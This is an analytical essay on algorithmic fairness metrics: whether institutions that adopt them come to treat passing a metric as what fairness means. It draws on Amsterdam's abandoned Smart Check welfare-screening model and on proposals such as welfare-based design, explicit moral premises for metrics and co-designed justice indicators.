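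These accounts explain why institutions under outside pressure adopt metrics, but many institutions adopt none. For example, few New York employers have published a bias audit, although some may be exempt from the law. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who work on AI systems in 23 countries. The researchers report that the last 14 interviewed described no formal techniques for promoting fairness, though some inspected their data or compared results between groups. The premise that institutions adopt a metric therefore has only partial support.

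### Five errors of abstraction

Programmers learn to treat a system as a black box, describing it only by its inputs and outputs. This abstraction lets them reuse the same code for many tasks. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that it leads to errors when applied to fairness, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, rather than of software on its own. They describe five of these errors, which they call traps.

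| Trap | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the decision | Developers guarantee that a bail tool treats races alike, but ignore how judges use its recommendations |
| Portability | Reusing a design in a setting that it does not suit | A court adopts a method that its developers designed for hiring |
| Formalism | Assuming that a formula can capture everything fairness means | An employer treats the four-fifths rule as the whole law of disparate impact |
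| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a new tool changes people's behaviour and values | Judges who see risk scores pay less attention to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best solution involves technology | A county buys a risk tool when it could simply release most people charged with non-violent crimes |

The framing trap can make an audit misleading even if its arithmetic is right. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 200 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group and half of those for the second. The court detains 200 people from the first group and 100 from the second, but an audit of the tool alone finds no disparity. New York's hiring law allows the same mistake. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone, the whole hiring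 process or some part of it.

A design can fail in a new setting because mistakes there have different consequences. An employer wastes an interview if a résumé screener wrongly passes a weak candidate, but a harmless defendant may go to jail if a bail tool wrongly flags them. Selbst and colleagues compare this to electrical equipment that French engineers designed for West Africa. It failed partly because they had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for electricity.

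Selbst and colleagues emphasise, in describing the formalism trap, that fairness depends on procedure and context and that people dispute its meaning. An employer that fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one that fires her for another reason may not. She loses her job either way, so a record of outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. People also change what counts as discrimination through court cases, legislation and campaigns, but a program keeps its developers' definition until someone rewrites it.

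The ripple effect trap includes changes in values as well as behaviour. Judges have at least seven reasons to punish someone, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. A risk score is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping a dangerous person off the streets. If only that reason is given a number, judges may come to give it more weight. Selbst and colleagues describe this as a possible consequence and call for more attention to when such shifts happen.

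Selbst and colleagues also explain how redefinition could occur, drawing on the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. When a technology is new, different groups want it to solve different problems. The argument ends, or reaches "closure", when influential groups consider the problem solved, whether or not it has been. One way to reach closure is to redefine the problem as something that an existing product already solves. Engineers might agree that fairness can be defined mathematically, and then assume that any system with such a definition built into it is fair. The people a system affects may have little say in this, because they are seldom included in the discussion. In 2019, however, Selbst and colleagues thought that researchers were still choosing between interpretations of fairness, so they were warning that redefinition could happen and did not show that it had.

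### Working to the number

Charles Goodhart proposed his law in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and found that they stopped working. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the use of these targets to the fight against inflation in the early 1970s. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people are under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, during which police improved the figures by leaving crimes out or recording them as less serious.

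Campbell's law is stronger than Goodhart's law as usually stated, because under Campbell's law both the measure and the thing being measured get worse. Value-added scores for teachers may have had both effects, since teaching to the test made the scores less informative and changed what pupils learned.

The best evidence that institutions adjust their decisions to meet fairness metrics comes from hiring in the United States. Raghavan and Kim, for example, describe firms that rebuild a model until its selection rates pass a fairness test. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) add in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that practitioners who strictly enforce the four-fifths rule sometimes overlook other kinds of discrimination.

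*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes how the auditing company Eticas.ai adapted its broad method for finding bias into software for the specific tests that New York City's law requires. An employer that passes those tests has no reason under that law to pay for a broader audit. But Galdon Clavell and González Sendino wrote the paper partly to help other cities avoid the law's limitations. They could build a product around the city's metrics without believing those metrics were enough.

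The premise that institutions work toward a metric is therefore well supported for US hiring, where the law gives them a reason to, but less certain elsewhere. The practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed mostly tried to make their models accurate and meet their clients' needs, and they often put deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness. Some may have replaced fairness with a measure of accuracy without ever adopting a fairness metric.

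### Whether people now mean the metric

A researcher could test whether people have come to define fairness as passing a metric by asking them whether a system could pass its fairness metric and still be unfair. People who define it that way would find the idea contradictory, while people with an independent idea of fairness would understand it, even if they thought the system was fair. The existing studies did not ask this, so they provide only indirect evidence about the premise.

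*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness at least partly as a lack of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 also defined it as a formal property of the system. Of the other 25 papers, 23 treated fairness as shaped by history, power and inequality. At first sight, this difference suggests that engineers have replaced justice with statistics.

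But 19 of the engineering reviews also defined fairness by how decisions are made, including whether the process is respectful. Only one of the 45 listed any metric for respectful treatment or for the information people receive. The engineers' idea of fairness was therefore wider than what they measured, which fits goal displacement better than redefinition. The challenge the reviews mentioned most often was that fairness depends on context.

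Valença and de Souza Santos selected the humanities papers partly for their criticism of engineers' approaches, so the selection accounts for some of the contrast. They also compared the two fields over roughly the same period. To show that measurement changed engineers' idea of fairness, they would have needed evidence of what engineers thought before adopting the metrics.

The interviews by Boufaied and colleagues show more confusion about the meaning of fairness than change in it. Asked what fairness meant, 12 of the 26 practitioners talked about the quality and balance of data, 10 about how a model behaves and four about ethical responsibility. One said that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Another considered fairness an ethical term and had no "quantification for it". A third had never heard of fairness in this context.

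One participant's remark fits the premise more closely. The participant's team gave a chatbot the same question as if from Christians and from Muslims, and called it fair when the results were equal. But the remark might describe only how the team tests chatbots. The researchers also explained fairness, with examples, to participants unfamiliar with it, so some of the later answers may reflect that explanation.

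Fairness toolkits show a similar gap between what people say and do. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen for variety from 57 candidates. Most presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers, yet they also described fairness as a social matter and recommended involving a wider range of people, usually without explaining how. This suggests that their makers did not think fairness was only a statistic. People who use toolkits also seem to want more than a number. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that practitioners needed help putting fairness problems in context and discussing them with non-technical colleagues. Some software does use the word "fair" more narrowly. Aequitas, for example, applies it to any ratio within a set range.

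Researchers often use "fair" in both senses in the same paper. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) gives the 80% rule as a common test of whether a classifier is fair. It then describes fairness as a family of criteria and says the choice among them depends on the values of the people involved. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) says the choice of metric determines what "fairness" means in practice. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) warns against treating mathematical criteria as sufficient for fairness and suggests they are better understood as measures of particular kinds of unfairness.

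A technical definition of a word does not have to change how people ordinarily understand it. Physicists define work as force multiplied by distance, so a person who stands still holding a heavy box does no work on it, but physicists still know that holding the box is tiring. Similarly, a computer scientist who defines a fair classifier by a formula may still think that a fair trial includes a hearing.

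The clearest case of redefinition is the legal term "disparate impact", which computer scientists often use for a ratio alone, whether or not the employer can justify the disparity. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), subtitled "Not a Purely Technical but Socio-Technical Property", defines it as a ratio of at least 0.8. Valença and de Souza Santos found disparate impact listed as a metric in 11 of their 45 reviews. A lawyer may therefore misunderstand a developer who says that a system has no disparate impact. But this change has affected one term in one profession. Lawyers still use the legal meaning, and several computer scientists have objected to using the term for a ratio alone.

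An institution can also write a metric into its rules without changing anyone's view of what is just, and such rules alone would cause many of the harms that critics fear. For example, a company might let staff report a system as unfair only when its ratio is below 0.8. If the ratio is 0.8 or higher and the system rejects an applicant for an absurd reason, staff can't report it as unfair, even if they all sympathise with the applicant. The draft European standard on bias could have a similar effect if it lets companies decide which biases count as unwanted.

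The broader claim that people come to mean the metric when they speak of fairness is still conjecture. The public still calls many things unfair that no group metric covers, and decades of statistical work on test bias did not bring testing experts and the public to agree on what was fair. Some researchers are now comparing metrics with people's concerns. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) examines whether the cases with the largest disparities are the ones people think matter most. Better evidence of this change in meaning would come from following organisations before and after they adopt a metric, to see whether staff stop recognising complaints they used to take seriously.

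### What measurement has revealed

*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes a cycle in which people expect too much of new indicators, then become too pessimistic when society does not change as they hoped. Defenders of fairness metrics could say that the argument for redefinition belongs to the pessimistic stage. Even Campbell did not want researchers to stop measuring. Abebe and colleagues recount that he urged researchers to evaluate policies instead of judging the students or welfare recipients the policies were meant to help. Researchers can use fairness metrics in this way, to evaluate the institution that makes the decisions.

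Abebe and colleagues call this use of computing a diagnostic. Latanya Sweeney found that online adverts related to arrests were more likely to appear when people searched for first names common among African Americans. Someone who saw one of these adverts could not have known about the pattern. The study of health costs as a proxy for need also showed a pattern, the system's underestimation of Black patients' needs, that no patient or doctor could have seen from one case.

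Measuring fairness does not seem to have narrowed people's idea of justice in the debate over facial recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial analysis systems performed much worse on women and people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had improved their systems' accuracy for these groups. The debate continued, and further research and campaigning led several US cities to ban police from using facial recognition. Nabil Hassein had already pointed out that making the technology equally accurate for every race is a different aim from restricting police surveillance.

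Arguing from numbers can still narrow a debate. Abebe and colleagues cite the sociologist Kevin Haggerty on campaigners who opposed surveillance cameras by saying that they did not work, which left the campaigners with less to say against cameras that did work. Diagnosing a problem may also change nothing, because governments have long known the extent of homelessness and mass incarceration but lacked the will to address them.

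### Discretion as the alternative

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if regulators require suitable records. A hiring manager may not know or admit why they rejected someone. An algorithm's developers have to specify what it predicts, and an auditor can change an applicant's details and run the algorithm again. On this view, an imperfect metric should be compared with unexamined human judgment. Selbst and colleagues, who criticise the metrics, also accept that the judgments of probation officers and judges leave plenty of room for bias.

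People who rely on discretion often describe their aims vaguely. An employer wants the "most qualified" applicant, and a social worker acts in a child's "best interests". Abebe and colleagues argue that having to write such an aim as a formula may reveal a disagreement that the vague words had hidden. Their example is subsidies that protect households from a financial crisis.

Suppose an agency can give a subsidy to one of two households. Without it, the first has a 90% chance of a crisis and the second a 40% chance. The subsidy would reduce the first household's chance to 80% or the second's to 10%.

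| | Household 1's risk | Household 2's risk | Expected number of crises | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help household 1 | 80% | 40% | 1.2 | 80% |
| Help household 2 | 90% | 10% | 1.0 | 90% |

An agency that wants to protect whoever is at greatest risk should help the first household, while one that wants as few crises as possible should help the second. Officials could agree for years to "help families in need" without noticing that they disagreed about which of these goals to pursue.

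The same kind of precision gave critics of bail tools one of their arguments from justice. The legal question at a bail hearing is whether a defendant will flee or violently harm someone. Many tools instead predict whether the defendant will miss a court date, which people may do because they confuse the time or lack transport. Because the developers had to choose an outcome to predict, critics could point to the mismatch. More than a hundred civil rights organisations have opposed these tools in their current form or raised serious concerns about them.

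These are good arguments against replacing metrics with unexamined discretion. They are less persuasive against critics such as Narayanan, who want reasons and hearings as well as better numbers. They also do not show that an algorithm should make the decision, since researchers can apply the same statistics to human decisions, as they did with police searches in California. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that developers may write the formula in private and often choose measures because the data are cheap.

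### Replacing a metric and improving a concept

People often criticise fairness metrics as unfair, and they sometimes succeed in changing them. They could not call a metric unfair if it had become what they meant by fairness. An earlier version of New York's rules for hiring tools that score candidates compared groups' average scores. The city replaced this with a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither version reliably detects bias, because each can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

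Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 from each group score above the median. The city's ratio is 1, meaning no disparity. But if the 20 highest scorers all belong to one group and the employer interviews only them, nobody from the other group gets an interview. Most people see the problem at once, but someone who thought "unbiased" meant having a ratio of 1 could not make sense of the criticism that this outcome is biased.

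This is good evidence that no single metric has come to define fairness, but weaker evidence about whether regulators and engineers now assume that fairness must mean comparing results. The city replaced one statistic with another, and Filippi and colleagues want one that covers the whole range of scores. A candidate who thinks employers should not score people at all would find little support on either side of that dispute.

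Even if measurement changes what people mean by fairness, the change could be an improvement. The conclusion of the four-premise argument is only that the goal has changed, so critics need a further premise to show that something has been lost. Thermometers changed people's idea of temperature for the better. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench beside it, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both, and people learned to distinguish temperature from how cold something feels. Abebe and colleagues think that research on algorithms has similarly clarified the values at stake, partly by exposing the limits of the legal ideas that computer scientists had drawn on. Before the COMPAS dispute, many people could have said that a risk score should treat races alike without realising that this might mean either equal error rates or equal predictive value, and that a score usually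 cannot provide both.

The analogy with temperature is imperfect because physicists could check thermometers against one another and against melting ice. The main check on a fairness metric is people's judgment about what is unjust, and redefining fairness would alter that judgment. One way to tell whether a redefinition is an improvement or a loss is to ask whether people can still express their earlier complaints. People who learn why error rates and predictive value conflict can still object that a court is jailing harmless people, and can say more precisely which of them it is failing. But if people learn to call every ratio above 0.8 fair, they can no longer explain what is wrong with a useless hiring test that rejects every group at the same rate.

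## Attempts to keep fairness metrics answerable to justice

Amsterdam's Smart Check is the best-documented case of a government testing its own system against a fairness metric and acting on the result. The city built the model to screen welfare applications, adjusted it for fairness, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Researchers have proposed several ways to tie metrics more closely to what people are owed, and most address a problem Amsterdam faced.

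### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by three news organisations, reports that the city hoped a model could take over the first screening, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

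The model used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that might reveal a person's background. They also chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the developers took it from about 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, one of the newsrooms involved, describes several problems with this label. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and caseworkers may have been quicker to suspect some groups. The records also covered only people the city had chosen to investigate.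 More than half of those people had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with.

The city could have measured fairness in several ways. These are the results for its original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
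| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second measure suggests that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, while the other three suggest that it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. They rejected the second measure because they thought it was mainly about the model's efficiency.

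The false positive share is the percentage of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate, in the last row, counts only applicants whose applications were in order. By these figures, about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data had the label. If the city had brought the false positive share down to 13.7% for both groups, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. An applicant whose application was in order could reasonably object to that.

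### Finding and correcting a bias

In 2022 the developers ran the model on applications from the previous year and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

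The developers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western nationals with the label and non-Western nationals without it, and less to everyone else. This weakened the connection between nationality and the label. When they tested the new model on the earlier applications, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

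Reweighting made other disparities worse. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city did not know this because it had not checked results for parents. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists found it by sending their own tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

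### The objections of welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and in response to its comments they used fewer variables and left out age. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

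Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also objected that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. But de Zwart objected more basically to using data about people's past behaviour to judge what they would do. Neither de Zwart nor the council was asking for a smaller gap between groups.

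The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, later said of the reweighted model's results, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." By "fair" he seems to have meant that the model had passed the city's test. Passing addressed the developers' concern about bias, but not the council's view that the city should not run the experiment at all.

### The live pilot

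The pilot ran for about three months in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely more likely than they were to pick applications that deserved investigation. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Caseworkers | Original model, past applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
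|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |
| Dutch or non-Dutch nationals | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Dutch |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for the pilot, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data where more than half the cases had the label. The city could have fixed that easily. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 200 of them. If it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, that would be about 110 women and 90 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

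De Koning and others wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

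### Whether the metric failed

When the city tested the model on old applications, the metric gave false reassurance. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better at judging which applications to investigate. When the city last updated the entry, in September 2025, it listed the model as out of use but left both claims in place.

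Group figures from the pilot also exposed the failure. Without them, officials would have had no evidence that the bias had returned and might have kept a system that only appeared fair. They would not have learned about the caseworkers' bias either. The city went back to those caseworkers when it dropped the model, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, therefore considers the withdrawal "a bit like no decision".

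Smart Check is good evidence for measuring both a system in use and the process it would replace, but much weaker evidence that a metric can establish whether a system is just. If the pilot's figures had been balanced and its accuracy better, the city would probably have kept the model, and the Participation Council's objections would have been just as strong.

### Measuring what decisions do to people

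Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed how common fairness criteria can lead a college to admit a class that its whole committee would reject. They advise institutions to weigh the consequences of their decisions directly. For the hypothetical lender, this means putting a value on what happens to applicants. Suppose a repaid loan leaves the borrower one unit better off, a default leaves them one unit worse off, and a rejection changes nothing. Group A then gains an average of 0.30 units from the lender's decisions, and group B gains nothing on average. If the lender approved 180 more people in group B at random, selection rates would be equal and the lender would count as fair under demographic parity. But group B's average would fall to about −0.16, widening the welfare gap between the groups by about half.

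Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, turn this idea into a procedure:

1. State what each combination of decision and outcome is worth to the decision-maker.
2. Do the same for the people it decides about, using different values for different groups if necessary.
3. Choose a principle of justice. An egalitarian one minimises the difference between the groups' average welfare, while one based on the philosopher John Rawls maximises the average of the worst-off group.
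4. Calculate the results of many possible decision rules, and discard any rule that another beats on both the decision-maker's gain and fairness.
5. Show the remaining options to the people concerned before anyone chooses between them.

The choice of principle greatly affected the lender's gain in a standard German credit dataset. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum gain while doing almost as well as possible for the worst-off group, but less than 75% if it eliminated inequality between the groups. The egalitarian principle also permits levelling down. The hypothetical lender could satisfy it by rejecting everyone in group A, so that both groups gained nothing on average. The Rawlsian principle gives the lender no reason to do this, because rejecting group A would not help group B.

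Gupta and colleagues also tested lotteries in which an applicant's chance of approval rises gradually with their score. Across five datasets, two of them artificial, these often reduced inequality with little loss to the decision-maker. In the German data, however, a lottery with the same rule for everyone had almost no benefit on new cases. Lotteries with a different rule for each group still helped, but US lenders are not allowed to use most protected characteristics in this way.

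The main weakness is that someone has to supply the values. If a default harmed borrowers by two units instead of one, the lender's original decisions would leave group B worse off than if the lender had never lent to them. Gupta and colleagues say that their figures are only illustrations and that people may contest such values, so they recommend involving those affected. The calculation also still depends on the label, because it uses predicted outcomes to work out who gains.

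### Stating the moral premises of a metric

Another approach keeps the familiar metrics but requires whoever chooses one to explain the assumptions behind it. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) summarises a framework that Joachim Baumann and colleagues published in 2023. The framework breaks a metric into three choices: how much each decision benefits or harms a person, given their outcome; which people have an equal claim to that benefit; and how it should be shared among groups (equally, for example, or with a guaranteed minimum for every group).

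| Metric | What counts as a benefit | Who has an equal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Getting a loan | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | Getting a loan | Applicants who would repay |
| Predictive parity | Being able to repay | Approved applicants |
| Amsterdam's false positive share | Avoiding a needless investigation | All applicants |
| False positive rate for Smart Check | Avoiding a needless investigation | Applicants whose applications were in order |

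The metrics in the last two rows count the same harm and differ only in whose claims they compare. Amsterdam's officials explained why they cared about needless investigations, but that reason supports either metric. To justify their choice, they would also have needed to explain why the comparison should include people whose applications did need investigation.

Insurance shows how the premises can lead to a particular metric. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes work on fairness criteria for insurance pricing. In a 2023 paper, Baumann and the philosopher Michele Loi argued that neither demographic parity nor equalised odds suits insurance premiums, and recommended a form of calibration. If people should pay according to the risk they bring, customers who pay the same premium should cost the insurer the same on average, whatever their group. If men who pay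 £500 a year for car insurance claim £500 on average, and women who pay the same premium claim £400, the insurer is overcharging these women relative to the men.

Someone who thinks sick people should not pay more for health insurance will reject the premise. The framework cannot prove them wrong, but it lets them identify the step they disagree with. Calibration can also conceal discrimination, as in the example of the bank that scored people only by postcode. So even when a framework makes the moral assumptions explicit, an auditor still has to check which details the insurer used and whether its cost records are accurate.

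### Designing indicators with the people concerned

Most metrics compare outcomes and leave out respect and procedure. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) tried to include these by asking staff at Kiva what they would measure. Kiva is a US nonprofit that lets the public lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Its software recommends loans to lenders and so affects which borrowers get funded.

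The researchers held three workshops with nine employees from five departments. They gave participants realistic tasks, such as deciding what a new lender should see in search results. They asked them to choose the three most important considerations, weigh these against each other and suggest how to tell whether the result was fair. They then sorted the ideas using a theory of justice in workplaces.

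| Kind of justice | What it concerns | Examples of proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Whether the site portrays and informs people respectfully | The emotion in borrowers' photos, the depth and quality of information |
| Procedural | Whether recommendations are open, consistent and leave lenders a choice | Time left to fund a loan, the share of lenders who search for themselves |
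| Distributive | Who benefits | The lender's risk compared with the loan's impact, people's views of whether outcomes are fair |

The discussions revealed conflicts that a single metric would have hidden. Photos help lenders see borrowers as people, but one participant thought it unfair that a clear photo of a smiling face would probably attract more money. Another suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the site, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. A third worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans mattered most. Every workshop agreed on three indicators, but participants could not say how to combine them into an overall judgment.

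One of the most popular indicators was conversion, roughly how many visitors become regular lenders. Participants reasoned that more lenders would mean more loans for borrowers. But any online business might track conversion, and it is a distant proxy for fairness. Kiva could raise it by promoting the borrowers with the most appealing photos, which is the unfairness one participant described.

No borrowers or lenders took part. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues cited privacy, language and logistical difficulties, and relied on employees to represent the people they work with. They have not yet built the dashboard that would display the indicators, so there is no evidence of how it would affect Kiva's recommendations. Amsterdam did consult the people its model would affect, but gave them no say over whether to use it.

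### Searching for a less unequal model

Developers can often find several models that are equally accurate but treat groups differently. Searching for the least unequal one does not require agreement on a complete theory of justice, because a disparity that serves no purpose is hard to defend on most views. The search also fits the step in US disparate-impact law where the plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative.

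Suppose the hypothetical lender finds a new model that makes the same decisions as the old one for group A. In group B, it approves 180 of the 200 people who would repay and 180 of the 800 who would not. Like the old model, it is right about 800 of the 1,000 people in group B, but it raises the group's selection rate from 32% to 36%. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's rises from 0.64 to 0.72.

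Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the new model is as good. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and a default costs it 6, the 20 extra defaults cost 120 units and the 20 extra repayments earn 20. The new model also creates a gap in true positive rates, which are now 80% in group A and 90% in group B. The lender still has to decide which disparity to reduce and how much profit to give up.

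A lender that finds no better model may not have looked hard enough. Wilms and Heitz address this by calculating the best combinations of fairness and gain that any decision rule could achieve with the same data. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness metrics, these combinations come from setting thresholds for each group on people's chances of success. An auditor needs only a good estimate of how those chances are distributed in each group to check how far a lender's results fall short of the best possible.

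Falling short of the calculated limit does not prove that the lender had a lawful alternative, since the best rules may treat people differently because of their group. For some metrics, the best rules also include cherry-picking, in which an institution prefers people with lower chances of success. The limit will also be wrong if the label is wrong.

If developers searching for a fairer model try hundreds on one sample and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups, some of its apparent fairness will be due to luck. On past applications, Amsterdam's reweighted model looked fairer and more accurate than the city's caseworkers, but it lost both advantages in the pilot. Developers should therefore test the chosen model on new cases before relying on it.

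### Whether to predict at all

The Participation Council wanted the city to decide whether to use a model before discussing how to make one fair. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues propose a similar order in a 2022 paper on when such tools are justified. They consider whether a tool predicts what its makers say it predicts (validity), whether its aims fit the values of the people concerned (value alignment) and whether it performs consistently (reliability).

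Smart Check had problems with all three. Its label recorded investigators' judgments, which might not match whether an application contained a serious error. The committee representing welfare recipients opposed it, and its results changed between the test on past applications and the pilot. The city could have seen the first two problems before it spent money on reweighting.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues go further in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which concerns systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. They studied eight consequential examples and found the same objections applied to all eight. For instance, training data rarely match the setting where an institution uses the system, and giving people a real chance to contest decisions reduces the savings that justified automation. Because better design does not easily remove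 these faults, they argue that developers should have to prove a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

Smart Check is a borderline case, because it estimated whether an existing application needed investigation, and an investigator could check that estimate. The objection that nobody can foresee a person's future is therefore weaker here than for a score that predicts reoffending, but the objection about training data is just as strong.

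The best argument against refusing to use a model is that another way of deciding stays in place. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias Amsterdam made no systematic attempt to correct. The city could avoid relying on either the model or caseworkers' judgment by choosing applications at random, which would give every group the same chance of investigation. But if the council was right that 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 people investigated would be innocent. Random selection would therefore do badly on the council's own test of proportionality, despite doing well on group metrics.

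Opinions differ on how broadly the objection applies. Amnesty International opposes any use of AI for decisions like these in social services. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow it under strict conditions and only if it doesn't use characteristics such as gender. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, who led the research on Goodhart's law and fairness metrics, calls the use of algorithms to detect fraud a difficult question and suggests that preventing fraud might be better.

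An institution can also use prediction to decide whom to help. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Baumann worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a similar system that identifies people to contact about help with their rent. Its mistakes can still be unfair, because someone it overlooks may lose their home, but someone it wrongly selects gets an offer of help instead of an investigation.

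### Who can overrule the metric

Of these proposals, only refusing to predict needs no new proxy, but the people who then make the decisions will have proxies of their own, such as a caseworker's idea of a suspicious file. The others use values as proxies for welfare, indicators for respect, or a label for the outcome. Each can go wrong in ways its designers did not expect, so it matters who has the authority to set the result aside.

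In Amsterdam, officials chose the fairness metric for Smart Check, and Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The elected city council learned about the system only in March 2023, after years of development, and did not vote on it. Political pressure still had some effect, because Groot Wassink expected criticism if the city kept a biased system. People who thought the system was wrong even if it was unbiased had no comparable influence.

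Open Research Amsterdam, a site that documents the city's projects, nevertheless presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input", without mentioning that the council had asked the city to stop. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. The official decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check.

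Rules from Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) provide for a new Advisory Council of welfare recipients and organisations that represent them. The council may advise the city's executive unprompted, so it could object to a future model early. But unless it can also delay or stop a model, the city could again accept suggestions about variables and ignore objections to having the model at all.
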